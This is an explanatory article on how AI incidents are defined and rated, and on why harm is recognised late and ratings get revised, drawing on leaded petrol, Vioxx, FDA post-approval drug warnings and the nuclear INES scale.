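# Harm recognised late, and how AI incidents are reclassified as their consequences unfold

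## Why harm is recognised late and what it means to reclassify an incident

An incident report is a written account of something that went wrong with a machine, product or service. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and other safety-critical industries have long collected such reports, and artificial intelligence (AI) has had a public collection since November 2020. Whoever files or records a report usually has to rate the event's severity, often before some of the harm has appeared or anyone has traced it to its cause. Officials recognised the harm from some technologies, such as leaded petrol, only decades after people were first exposed. Reclassification is a recorded change in an event's severity, type or cause, made after the first report because later evidence does not fit the original classification.

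### Hazards, near misses and incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states, is a main source of the vocabulary for AI incidents. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that it "could plausibly lead" to such harm. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, therefore counts as a hazard.

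A severity rating grades how much harm an event did or could have done. The OECD's grades are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A death makes an incident serious, and a disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society. Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and that the harm can go on for a long time. They leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. Several laws have their own definitions of a serious incident, which determine what a company must report.

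*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) builds these grades into a form with 29 entries, seven of them mandatory, including severity. The number of people affected and the date of the first known occurrence are optional, so a reporter may have to grade an event whose extent nobody has measured.

The other source is the AI Incident Database, a public archive whose editors work largely from press reports. Its current guide, Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. It calls alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected" an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022)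 because the review queue had filled with reports of risks that were not tied to a harmful event.

The OECD's and the database's definitions differ most on near misses. The OECD treats them as hazards, while the database's editors treat them as incidents if something outside the system prevented the harm. The editors also record allegations without ruling on them, whereas the OECD wording requires that harm occurred. They want a specific event or a traceable episode, while the OECD's "series of events" leaves more room for harm that builds up gradually. Harm that has happened but that nobody has noticed is already an incident under the OECD wording, but in the database it can be no more than an issue until someone finds it.

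| Event | Under the OECD wording | In the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Hazard, if injury was plausible | Usually not near harm |
| Researchers show that marks on a stop sign fool a vision system | Hazard | Issue |
| A study finds a disparity across thousands of automated decisions but identifies no single case | Possibly an incident, as a series of events | Issue |

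Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, agree with the database on near misses, citing usage in safety science. In practice, near misses are hard to distinguish from actual harm. In an early set of labels on the AI Incident Database, coders marked 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. A total that includes near misses needs to be labelled as such, because "incident" on its own means harm that happened.

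### The four parts of the recognition lag

The recognition lag is the time between first exposure to a cause and official acknowledgement of the harm. It has four parts. Latency is the time from exposure until the injury appears, and detection is the time from then until somebody notices that injuries have risen. Attribution is the time investigators need to tie the injuries to their cause, and acknowledgement is the time a regulator, court or government takes to accept the link.

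In a hypothetical case, a chain of clinics starts using a program in 2030 to set doses of a thyroid drug, and the doses are slightly too high. Over several years, the excess thins patients' bones.

| Part of the lag | What brings it to an end | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The first additional fractures occur, in 2036 | 6 |
| Detection | An insurer's analyst notices the rise, in 2039 | 3 |
| Attribution | A study compares clinics with and without the program, in 2043 | 4 |
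| Acknowledgement | The regulator accepts the finding and orders a correction, in 2045 | 2 |
| **Whole recognition lag** | | **15** |

Biology accounts for six of the fifteen years. The other nine depend on record-keeping and institutions. Pooled fracture records would have sped up detection, and a log of every dose would have sped up attribution. The injuries also continue after the regulator's 2045 order. A patient who took a first high dose in 2044 might break a bone in 2050.

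The four parts may not occur in this order. A pharmacologist might have suspected the doses in 2031, before the first fracture, but had no injured patients as evidence. Incident records can also hide the lag. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to date an incident by the harmful event or, failing that, by the first harm. If neither date is available, editors use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then that of the first public report. An incident dated by one of these later events looks recent however long ago the exposure began.

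### Why the lag can be long

Slow injury lengthens latency. It also makes attribution harder, because the product changes while the injury develops. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. An investigator in the thyroid case would need the version of the program that ran in 2030, which the clinics may no longer have.

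When a harm affects many people slightly, the main delay is in detecting it. Suppose a pricing program overcharges five million customers by £4 a month. The overcharges total £240 million a year, but hardly any customer loses enough to complain. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) discuss harms of this kind, which look insignificant individually but are severe in aggregate, in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They argue that developers may be unable to detect such effects at all, in which case discovery depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Automated monitoring has gaps even for ordinary faults. In a study they cite, humans rather than monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative-AI cloud services.

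A bird strike on an airliner, by contrast, is a sudden event with an obvious cause. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems capture 91 per cent of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft. The harm from pesticides is more like the harm to the overcharged customers. It is so dispersed that farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies all take part in reporting it.

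Attribution is slowest when the injury has many other causes. In the thyroid case, if 1 per cent of comparable patients break a bone in any year and the program raises the figure to 1.2 per cent, a clinic with 500 such patients would see six fractures a year instead of five. That difference is well within the normal variation of about two either way. Across 500,000 patients, the same effect would produce 6,000 fractures instead of 5,000. Chance would explain a difference of only about 70, so the pooled records would show the effect clearly.

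Even with the pooled records, no one can tell which patients the program hurt, because five in every six of the fractures would have happened anyway. This matters for any record built on single events. To decide whether AI played a part, Atherton and McGregor ask editors to consider whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. Each fracture, taken alone, probably would have, although the program causes 1,000 of them a year. If a study reported only the statistical excess, editors would normally enter it in the database as an issue.

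Finally, the companies that hold the evidence of harm, such as logs, are often the ones that would face the fines, recalls and lawsuits. Sidhu and colleagues find that the major regulations and standards give the main duty of monitoring to the companies that develop, supply or run AI systems. Wei and Heim conclude that a voluntary reporting scheme meant for learning fails if the people who report to it fear a penalty, and that schemes rarely combine learning with accountability for this reason. McGregor and colleagues suggest a partial solution, a lower reporting tier that does not presume an incident. A company could disclose first, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties, and leave the classification until later.

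### Four kinds of reclassification

A provisional rating is a severity rating that is based on early information and open to change. Suppose that one of the invented clinics reports in 2035 that several patients on high doses have a racing pulse. On the OECD scale, that is an incident. It becomes a serious incident once doctors have linked the doses to fractures and to deaths that followed the fractures. **Raising a severity rating** in this way is the simplest kind of reclassification, and it does not show that the clinic was careless in 2035. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against hindsight bias, which is treating a later recall or verdict as though the risk had been obvious at the time. They recommend preserving the chronology and separating what people knew at each stage. Editors can do this by adding a dated second rating instead of overwriting the first.

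An incident's severity rating is lowered when a suspected poisoning turns out to be a faulty blood test, or when an injury that looked permanent heals. With AI incidents, later evidence may also cast doubt on the AI system's role, as when a video that a newspaper called AI-generated proves to be genuine. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise such a record to reflect the doubt. If no evidence for the AI claim remains, the record may have to change category or be removed from the incident collection.

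The third kind, **turning a hazard or near miss into an incident**, can depend on a single confirmed case. By 2022 the AI Incident Database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. McGregor and colleagues explained that the database's editors had not accepted these as incidents because they knew of no Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. One such case would let the editors open an incident and attach all the reports. McGregor and colleagues also acknowledged another reading, in which the system's existence affects Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. On that reading the harm had already begun, so a hazard can become an incident without any new event if the view of what counts as harm changes. The database already counts near misses as incidents, so if an injury from one comes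 to light later, the OECD label changes from hazard to incident but the database's total stays the same.

**Merging scattered events into one pattern** changes the number of incidents counted. The database classes a repeat as a "variant", meaning a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Its editors may also keep one record for a whole campaign, such as a coordinated fraud, alongside records for particular events within it. Sidhu and colleagues treat the underlying problem as open, since there is no agreed rule for when an incident begins and ends, or for whether repeats of one failure count once or many times. The choice has large effects on statistics. If investigators merge 300 fracture reports into one dosing failure, the number of incidents falls by 299 and the severity of the remaining incident rises.

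### The Collingridge dilemma

A long recognition lag also limits what anyone can still do about the harm. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time those effects are plain, changing it is expensive and slow.

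Collingridge's own example was the motor car. In 1908, as Croy recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), designers could have changed it easily, but they had no way to foresee air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time the harms were clear, the car was hard to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first, so that changing one means changing many. Groups with an interest in keeping the technology also form around it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes.

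Expertise can become entrenched in the same way. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) discusses Collingridge's account of how a few experts can dominate a field. He called this the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Secrecy rules and unequal funding of experts make such errors harder to discover.

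Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can find its mistakes quickly and cheaply, and if those mistakes cost little and are quick to fix. He preferred many small units to a few large ones and low fixed costs to high ones, and accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive.

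Croy objects that nobody can tell, in a technology's early days, how much to spend on corrigibility. In 1908 no one had the foresight or the means to monitor exhaust fumes, so no one could have worked out what the monitoring would cost. He adds that ignorance is rarely complete, since the consequences of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the first motor cars. He would settle for having some corrigible options among those under development. His objection is strong against expensive commitments such as factories and fuel networks, but weaker against a severity rating, which an agency can mark as provisional and revise cheaply if somebody keeps collecting evidence after the first report.

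## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at the car maker General Motors (GM), found that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engine "knock", the premature ignition that held back more powerful engines. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Over that century officials went from calling the additive safe for general use to accepting that no level of lead in a child's blood is known to be safe. Needleman and Gee reconstruct the case from letters, hearings and committee reports in their chapter *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Herbert Needleman played a major part in these events, and the lead industry attacked him personally, so the chapter's judgements of motive need more caution than its dates and figures.

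### Warnings and deaths, 1922 to 1924

Midgley knew that alcohol was an alternative to lead. In October 1921 he drove to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol, and praised the fuel at the meeting. But alcohol was expensive, and GM could patent the use of tetraethyl lead. In 1924 GM, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and they kept the word "lead" out of the additive's name and advertising.

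The first warning of a danger to the public came in 1922, the year before sales began. Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered this, since tiny daily amounts of lead build up in the body. Midgley replied that GM had thought about it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected the average street to be free of detectable lead. On the OECD's scale, leaded petrol was then a hazard, but nobody had measured how serious it was.

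In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at plants in Deepwater, New Jersey, and Dayton, Ohio. Reporters from *The New York Times* traced more than 300 poisonings at Deepwater, which the workers called the "house of butterflies" after the insects they hallucinated.

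These injuries appeared almost immediately and had an obvious cause, and New York State soon banned the sale of leaded petrol. But they gave little evidence of the risk to drivers and children, who breathed far smaller doses for far longer. The companies blamed careless workers. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the US Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that found no danger to the public. GM had paid for the work, and the Ethyl Corporation had the right to comment on and approve drafts. The dean of Harvard Medical School and other critics objected that the Bureau had used too few animals and exposed them for too short a time.

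### The provisional rating of 1926

Cumming called a conference in Washington in May 1925 that lasted less than seven hours. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who worked for the industry, said that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone could show an actual danger. He thought it wrong to give up such a valuable product because of opinions. Under this rule, sales continued as long as the evidence was inconclusive, and the companies paid for most of the research that could have settled the question. Several doctors at the conference wanted no sales until someone had shown that the fuel was safe.

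The two sides also disagreed about what an absence of victims meant. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official whom the Ethyl Corporation also paid as a consultant, argued that if leaded petrol were going to poison the public, some cases should have appeared in its 27 months of public use. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. Haven Emerson of Columbia University added that deaths were a poor measure of danger because they left out people who survived with mental damage. Hayhurst's 27 months were evidence against a harm that appeared quickly and that someone was counting, but they were almost no evidence against a slow harm to children whom no one was examining.

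The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months the committee studied 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers, but no small children. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that proper regulations controlled it. The members also wrote that longer exposure might lead to chronic disease in susceptible people, that wider use might create conditions unlike those they had studied, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". They urged the Public Health Service to ask Congress to fund long-term studies.

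The 1926 rating was provisional and came with a request for follow-up reports. The Public Health Service never carried out the studies, and for the next 40 years the Ethyl Corporation and GM paid for all research on the additive. A British committee took advice from Kehoe and Cumming and in 1930 found no risk even to traffic policemen. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl petrol, saying it was "entirely safe" as a motor fuel. The caveats of 1926 had disappeared, although almost no independent research had appeared since. By 1937 the additive was in at least 70 per cent of American petrol, and changing course had become expensive, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict.

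### Kehoe, Patterson and "normal" lead

Kehoe based his central argument on a comparison between workers who handled the additive and others at the same plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was naturally present in everyone and did no harm at ordinary levels. Critics pointed out that the second group breathed the same air. Kehoe then tested villagers outside Mexico City, far from industry, found lead in them, their food and their utensils, and took this as confirmation. But if every available control group is contaminated, a comparison can show only the effect of the extra lead, not any harm that both groups share.

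The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had dated the Earth at 4.5 billion years by measuring lead isotopes. He had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples with extreme care, and he used the same methods on Greenland ice, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies to establish a baseline that Kehoe had never had. Patterson and his colleagues estimated that modern bodies contained about 600 times as much lead as pre-industrial ones. In a 1965 article he proposed calling modern levels "typical" and keeping "natural" for levels before human contamination. The journal asked Kehoe to review the manuscript, and he recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

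At US Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe testified that lead in petrol was not a present danger. Patterson testified a week later that the body responds to lead along a continuum, with no sharp step between poisoning and no effect. If he was right, counting only severe cases would miss most of the harm. By then Patterson had lost a long-standing research contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute.

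### Needleman's study of milk teeth, 1979

From 1970 the US government paid for substantial research on children and lead, for the first time since 1925. Needleman was studying low doses and needed a record of past exposure, so he analysed milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. Teeth store lead as they grow, whereas a blood test mainly reflects recent exposure. He compared the lead content of the teeth with the children's intelligence and behaviour. According to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*, the children had no clinical signs of poisoning, and the tests also covered how well they processed speech and sound. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse, and their IQs were about five points lower on average.

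A five-point fall in average IQ greatly changes the number of children with very low or very high scores. Industry called five points insignificant, which may be true for one child. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 per cent of children score below 70. If the average falls to 95, about 4.8 per cent do. In a population of a million children, that is roughly 25,000 more with scores in the range of intellectual disability, and the number who score above 130 falls by more than half.

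One study of this kind could not prove that lead was the cause, because children with more lead in their bodies may also differ in other ways. A British government committee reported in 1980 that it could reach no clear conclusion about small amounts of lead. In 1988 an advisory group of Britain's Medical Research Council found that the evidence was consistent with a small effect but still did not prove one. Replication counted for more than the first result. In 1990 Needleman and a co-author pooled twelve later studies and found strong evidence of harm at levels well below the official threshold.

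The 1979 study came fifty-six years after leaded petrol was first sold. Most of that delay was in detecting the harm and attributing it. Latency accounts for little of it, since tests can detect the loss by the time a child starts school. The United States had no nationally representative survey of children's blood lead until 1976, so there was no earlier series that could have shown a rise.

### Blood lead falls with petrol lead

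Regulation began before Needleman's findings. In 1970 GM announced that it would fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the converters, so new cars would need unleaded petrol. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) separately ordered a gradual cut in the lead content of all petrol on health grounds. The manufacturers of lead additives sued and at first won. In 1976 an appeal court upheld the rules, holding that action under the Clean Air Act should come before the harm and, ideally, prevent it.

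Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in making petrol fell by 50 per cent, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The average for children fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans and household paint during these years, so petrol does not explain the entire fall. Evidence from Shanghai supports attributing a large share of it to petrol. The city began phasing out leaded petrol in 1997, and *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* records that the proportion of children there with blood lead above 10 µg/dL dropped from 57.8 to 25.7 per cent within a year.

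McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, used the same American survey to estimate the total damage. Their method had four steps:

1. They sorted 11,616 children aged one to four, surveyed between 1976 and 2016, into seven bands of blood lead.
2. For 1976 to 1993 they fitted equations that related the share of children in each band to that year's consumption of leaded petrol. They then used petrol records to predict the shares for 1940 to 1975, when no national blood data existed.
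3. They applied the shares to the number of people from each birth year who were alive in 2015.
4. They multiplied the number of people in each band by an IQ loss taken from an earlier pooled study of children in several countries, and added up the results.

The total loss from lead exposure in the United States was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person across a population of 318 million. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 points. More than 170 million people had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL as small children.

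The total includes lead from all sources, of which petrol was the largest. For the worst-affected birth years, it depends on predicted blood levels, because those children were already past early childhood when the survey began. The equations also attribute to petrol any fall in other lead sources that happened at the same time. If paint and food cans exposed children to more lead in the 1940s than in the 1970s, the figures for people born in the 1940s are probably too low. The total's order of magnitude is much more reliable than the exact nine-digit figure that McFarland and colleagues report.

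The list of harms was still growing a century after the refinery deaths. In December 2024 the same three researchers published an estimate of lead's effect on mental health. According to Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024), they expected the largest losses among people born from 1965 to 1980.

### One blood test under seven thresholds

The clearest example of reclassification is the blood lead level at which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) treats a child's result as a concern. Needleman and Gee give the values up to the 1990s. The CDC set the level at 5 µg/dL in 2012, according to Public Citizen's *New Study Examines Lead Exposure and Related Community Factors Among U.S. Children*, and cut it to 3.5 in November 2021, according to McFarland and colleagues. The table applies each level to one child with a result of 20 µg/dL.

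| Period | US level (µg/dL) | A result of 20 compared with the level | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 60 | One third | No concern |
| 1970s, first cut | 40 | Half | No concern |
| 1970s, second cut | 30 | Two thirds | No concern |
| 1980s | 25 | Four fifths | No concern |
| Early 1990s | 10 | Twice | Elevated |
| 2012 | 5 | Four times | Elevated |
| 2021 | 3.5 | 5.7 times | Elevated |

The parents of a two-year-old who had a blood lead level of 20 µg/dL in 1978 would have heard that the result was acceptable. It remained so throughout the 1980s and became a cause for concern when the child was about 15, too late to prevent any of the damage. The pooled study that McFarland and colleagues relied on links a rise from below 1 to 10 µg/dL with an average loss of about six IQ points, and a further rise to 20 with a smaller additional loss.

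The basis for the threshold changed along with the number. Sixty was roughly the level at which doctors could see symptoms such as abdominal pain and clumsiness. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* explains that the 2021 threshold of 3.5 is a statistical cut-off, with 97.5 per cent of American children aged one to five below it. The CDC uses it to find the most exposed children and does not claim that those below it are unharmed.

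A cut-off of this kind works only when most children have little exposure. McFarland and colleagues estimate that more than 7 per cent of Americans born between 1966 and 1975 had blood lead levels above 30 µg/dL in early childhood. A 97.5 per cent rule applied to those children would have set the level above 30, so the child with 20 would have passed. Britain came close to doing this in 1982, when the government set an action level of 25 after a survey had shown that the vast majority of people were already below it, according to Erik Millstone's panel in the chapter by Needleman and Gee.

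### Does hindsight pick the winners?

Leaded petrol is one of the cases in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two collections from the European Environment Agency, a European Union body. The first, published in 2001, described the history of 14 hazards to workers, the public and the environment and drew 12 lessons from them. Its theme was that officials had often ignored clear evidence of danger. The second added cases such as mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, along with newer and more disputed ones such as mobile phones. The agency set seven common questions for its case studies and sent the chapters to outside reviewers.

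The editors chose cases in which the warnings had proved right, and peer review does not correct for that selection. If regulators received 100 early warnings and ten proved right, a book about those ten would describe ten ignored experts and no false alarms, and its readers could not tell whether the ten came from 12 warnings or from 1,000. The cases are evidence that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a warning deserves belief. Henderson's 1925 prediction now looks far-sighted and Hayhurst's confidence foolish partly because of hindsight bias.

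The agency knew about the gap. While preparing the 2001 volume, its editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged false alarms. Most came from a few works by writers who alleged overreaction. They then judged each case, using reviews by international bodies where these existed. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist.

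| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm upheld | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The other three upheld cases were the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced.

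The figures support a narrower claim. All 88 cases are warnings that critics had called false alarms, so four out of 88 measures how well the critics chose their examples. The share of all warnings that prove false remains unknown. A warning also counts as a false alarm only if it led to regulation. The scare over the MMR vaccine and autism is excluded because no government restricted the vaccine, although large studies found no link. For anyone deciding whether to believe a warning, it was a false alarm. Another 32 cases are unsettled, and if later evidence showed that all of them were false alarms, the total would rise from four to 36, or 41 per cent of the list.

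Hansen also sat on the editorial team of the volume whose approach the chapter was testing, and some of the verdicts are generous to the original warning. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk because it damaged certain sensitive mountain forests, although the US assessment they cite found that most forest ecosystems were not known to be affected. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they publish the full list so that others can try. Even with these reservations, finding 28 real risks on a list of supposed false alarms weakens the accusers' case.

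False alarms can do serious harm too. In 1976, after an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the evidence pointed to a higher rate among the vaccinated. They suspended the programme before the end of the year. Hansen and Tickner suggest that unnecessary regulation usually comes to light quickly, but it took longer in their own case of food irradiation. The United States withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and did not approve new uses of irradiation until the 1980s.

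The 1926 committee offers the lesson from leaded petrol that depends least on hindsight. Its members did not know whether Henderson or Hayhurst was right, and they said so in writing and asked for studies to find out. Those studies would have been worth doing even if leaded petrol had proved harmless, and they would have cost far less than a mistaken ban. Hansen and Tickner similarly conclude from the false alarms that regulators should build re-evaluation into a decision from the start.

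## How drug, nuclear and bank regulators learned to revise a first rating, 1990 to 2025

The committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 asked for further studies, but no law obliged anyone to carry them out. Regulators of medicines, nuclear plants and banks now have written procedures for such follow-up, which describe how later evidence should change an early judgement.

### Drug safety after approval

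In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first judges a medicine when it approves the drug and its label, the official text that lists uses and risks. The evidence at that point is limited. According to the medical news site MDedge, most of the pivotal trials that support approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000, a trial in which 1,000 people take it has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one case. A six-month trial of any size would miss a harm that takes two years to develop.

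After approving a drug, the FDA collects adverse-event reports, which are accounts of patients who fell ill while taking it. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients but mandatory for manufacturers. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and an event, but not proof that the drug caused the event. A manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious reaction that the drug's label does not mention. It must also investigate the reaction and send a follow-up report within 15 days of learning anything new, such as a biopsy result or the patient's death. The follow-up report refers to the original case, so the FDA can update the case without counting it twice.

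FDA staff then search the reports for signals, meaning combinations of a drug and an illness that appear more often than expected. They cannot calculate how often a drug causes an illness, because the reports do not show how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported. One common method, the proportional reporting ratio, compares shares of reports instead. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 5,000 of the million reports about all other drugs. The shares are 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent, so the ratio is four. Under a widely used rule, a ratio of two or more is a signal if there are at least three cases and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation. A signal is only a reason to investigate, because a news story can prompt a rush of reports.

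Relying on doctors to report side effects works best for illnesses that are otherwise rare. A doctor whose 65-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect the patient's painkiller, and so may never file a report.

### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, one involved in inflammation and one that helps protect the stomach. Vioxx mainly blocked the first, so Merck expected it to cause fewer ulcers and bleeds.

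Merck's VIGOR trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Serious stomach problems were about half as common on Vioxx, but 0.4 per cent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen.

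The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether the difference arose because Vioxx caused heart attacks or because naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks to explain the whole gap, a much larger effect than trials had found for aspirin. In December 2005 the journal's editors announced that the article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Including them brought the totals to 20 on Vioxx and four on naproxen.

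FDA advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but the label did not mention the heart findings until April 2002, about two years after Merck first had them. The FDA could not order new wording at the time, so it had to negotiate it with the company.

Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval, when a placebo trial confirmed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck had assigned 2,586 patients to Vioxx or a placebo for three years to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. It stopped the trial after 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the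 power to require label changes and safety studies after approval.

The decisive evidence in this case came from randomised trials that Merck had designed to answer other questions. Adverse-event reports alone could not have separated the extra heart attacks from the many that arthritis patients have anyway.

### How often the first judgement on a drug changes

In a 2017 *JAMA* study of how common such revisions are, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications. Seventy-one drugs, or 32 per cent, had at least one of these events. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

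Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and only three were withdrawals, so a revision usually left the drug on sale with more information about its risks. Revisions can also come much later than four years. The review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier *JAMA* study that put a drug's chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal at 20 per cent over 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came more than seven years after the drug's introduction.

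The share of drugs with a revised rating depends heavily on what counts as a revision. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence, between 2011 and 2020. Thirty-six of them, or 69 per cent, had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Ross and colleagues did not count, so the 69 per cent is not directly comparable with their rate for drugs in general, which is about half as high. The cancer drugs had 12 boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals in total, so at most 23 per cent of them would count under the narrower definition.

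### The nuclear scale and its provisional ratings

Nuclear regulators rate accidents on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Experts drew it up in 1990 for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body based in Vienna. The scale has seven levels, from "anomaly" to "major accident", and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. As the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) explains, the rater checks an event against three criteria and uses the highest result:

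- **People and the environment:** the radiation doses that people received or the amount of radioactive material that escaped. This is the only criterion that can produce a level 6 or 7.
- **Barriers and controls:** damage inside the plant, such as a melted reactor core, up to level 5.
- **Defence in depth:** the failure of safeguards, up to level 3. This criterion covers near misses.

For large accidents the manual relies on the amount of radioactive material released, because a successful evacuation can keep doses low even when the accident is severe. Specialists can also estimate a release within weeks, whereas cancers caused by radiation can take decades to appear and look like other cancers. They can use the release as a substitute for the eventual harm because earlier research had linked radiation to cancer.

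To compare different mixtures of radioactive material, the rater converts each release into an equivalent amount of iodine-131, measured in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of radioactive decays per second. One TBq of caesium-137 counts as 40 TBq of iodine-131. The manual's suggested boundaries are about 500 TBq between levels 4 and 5, 5,000 between levels 5 and 6, and 50,000 between levels 6 and 7.

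The country where an event happens rates it. The manual encourages that country to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours if possible, and to issue a provisional rating if important facts are missing. The country should later publish a final rating and explain any difference from the provisional one. The system is voluntary, and the manual warns governments not to base emergency measures on the rating.

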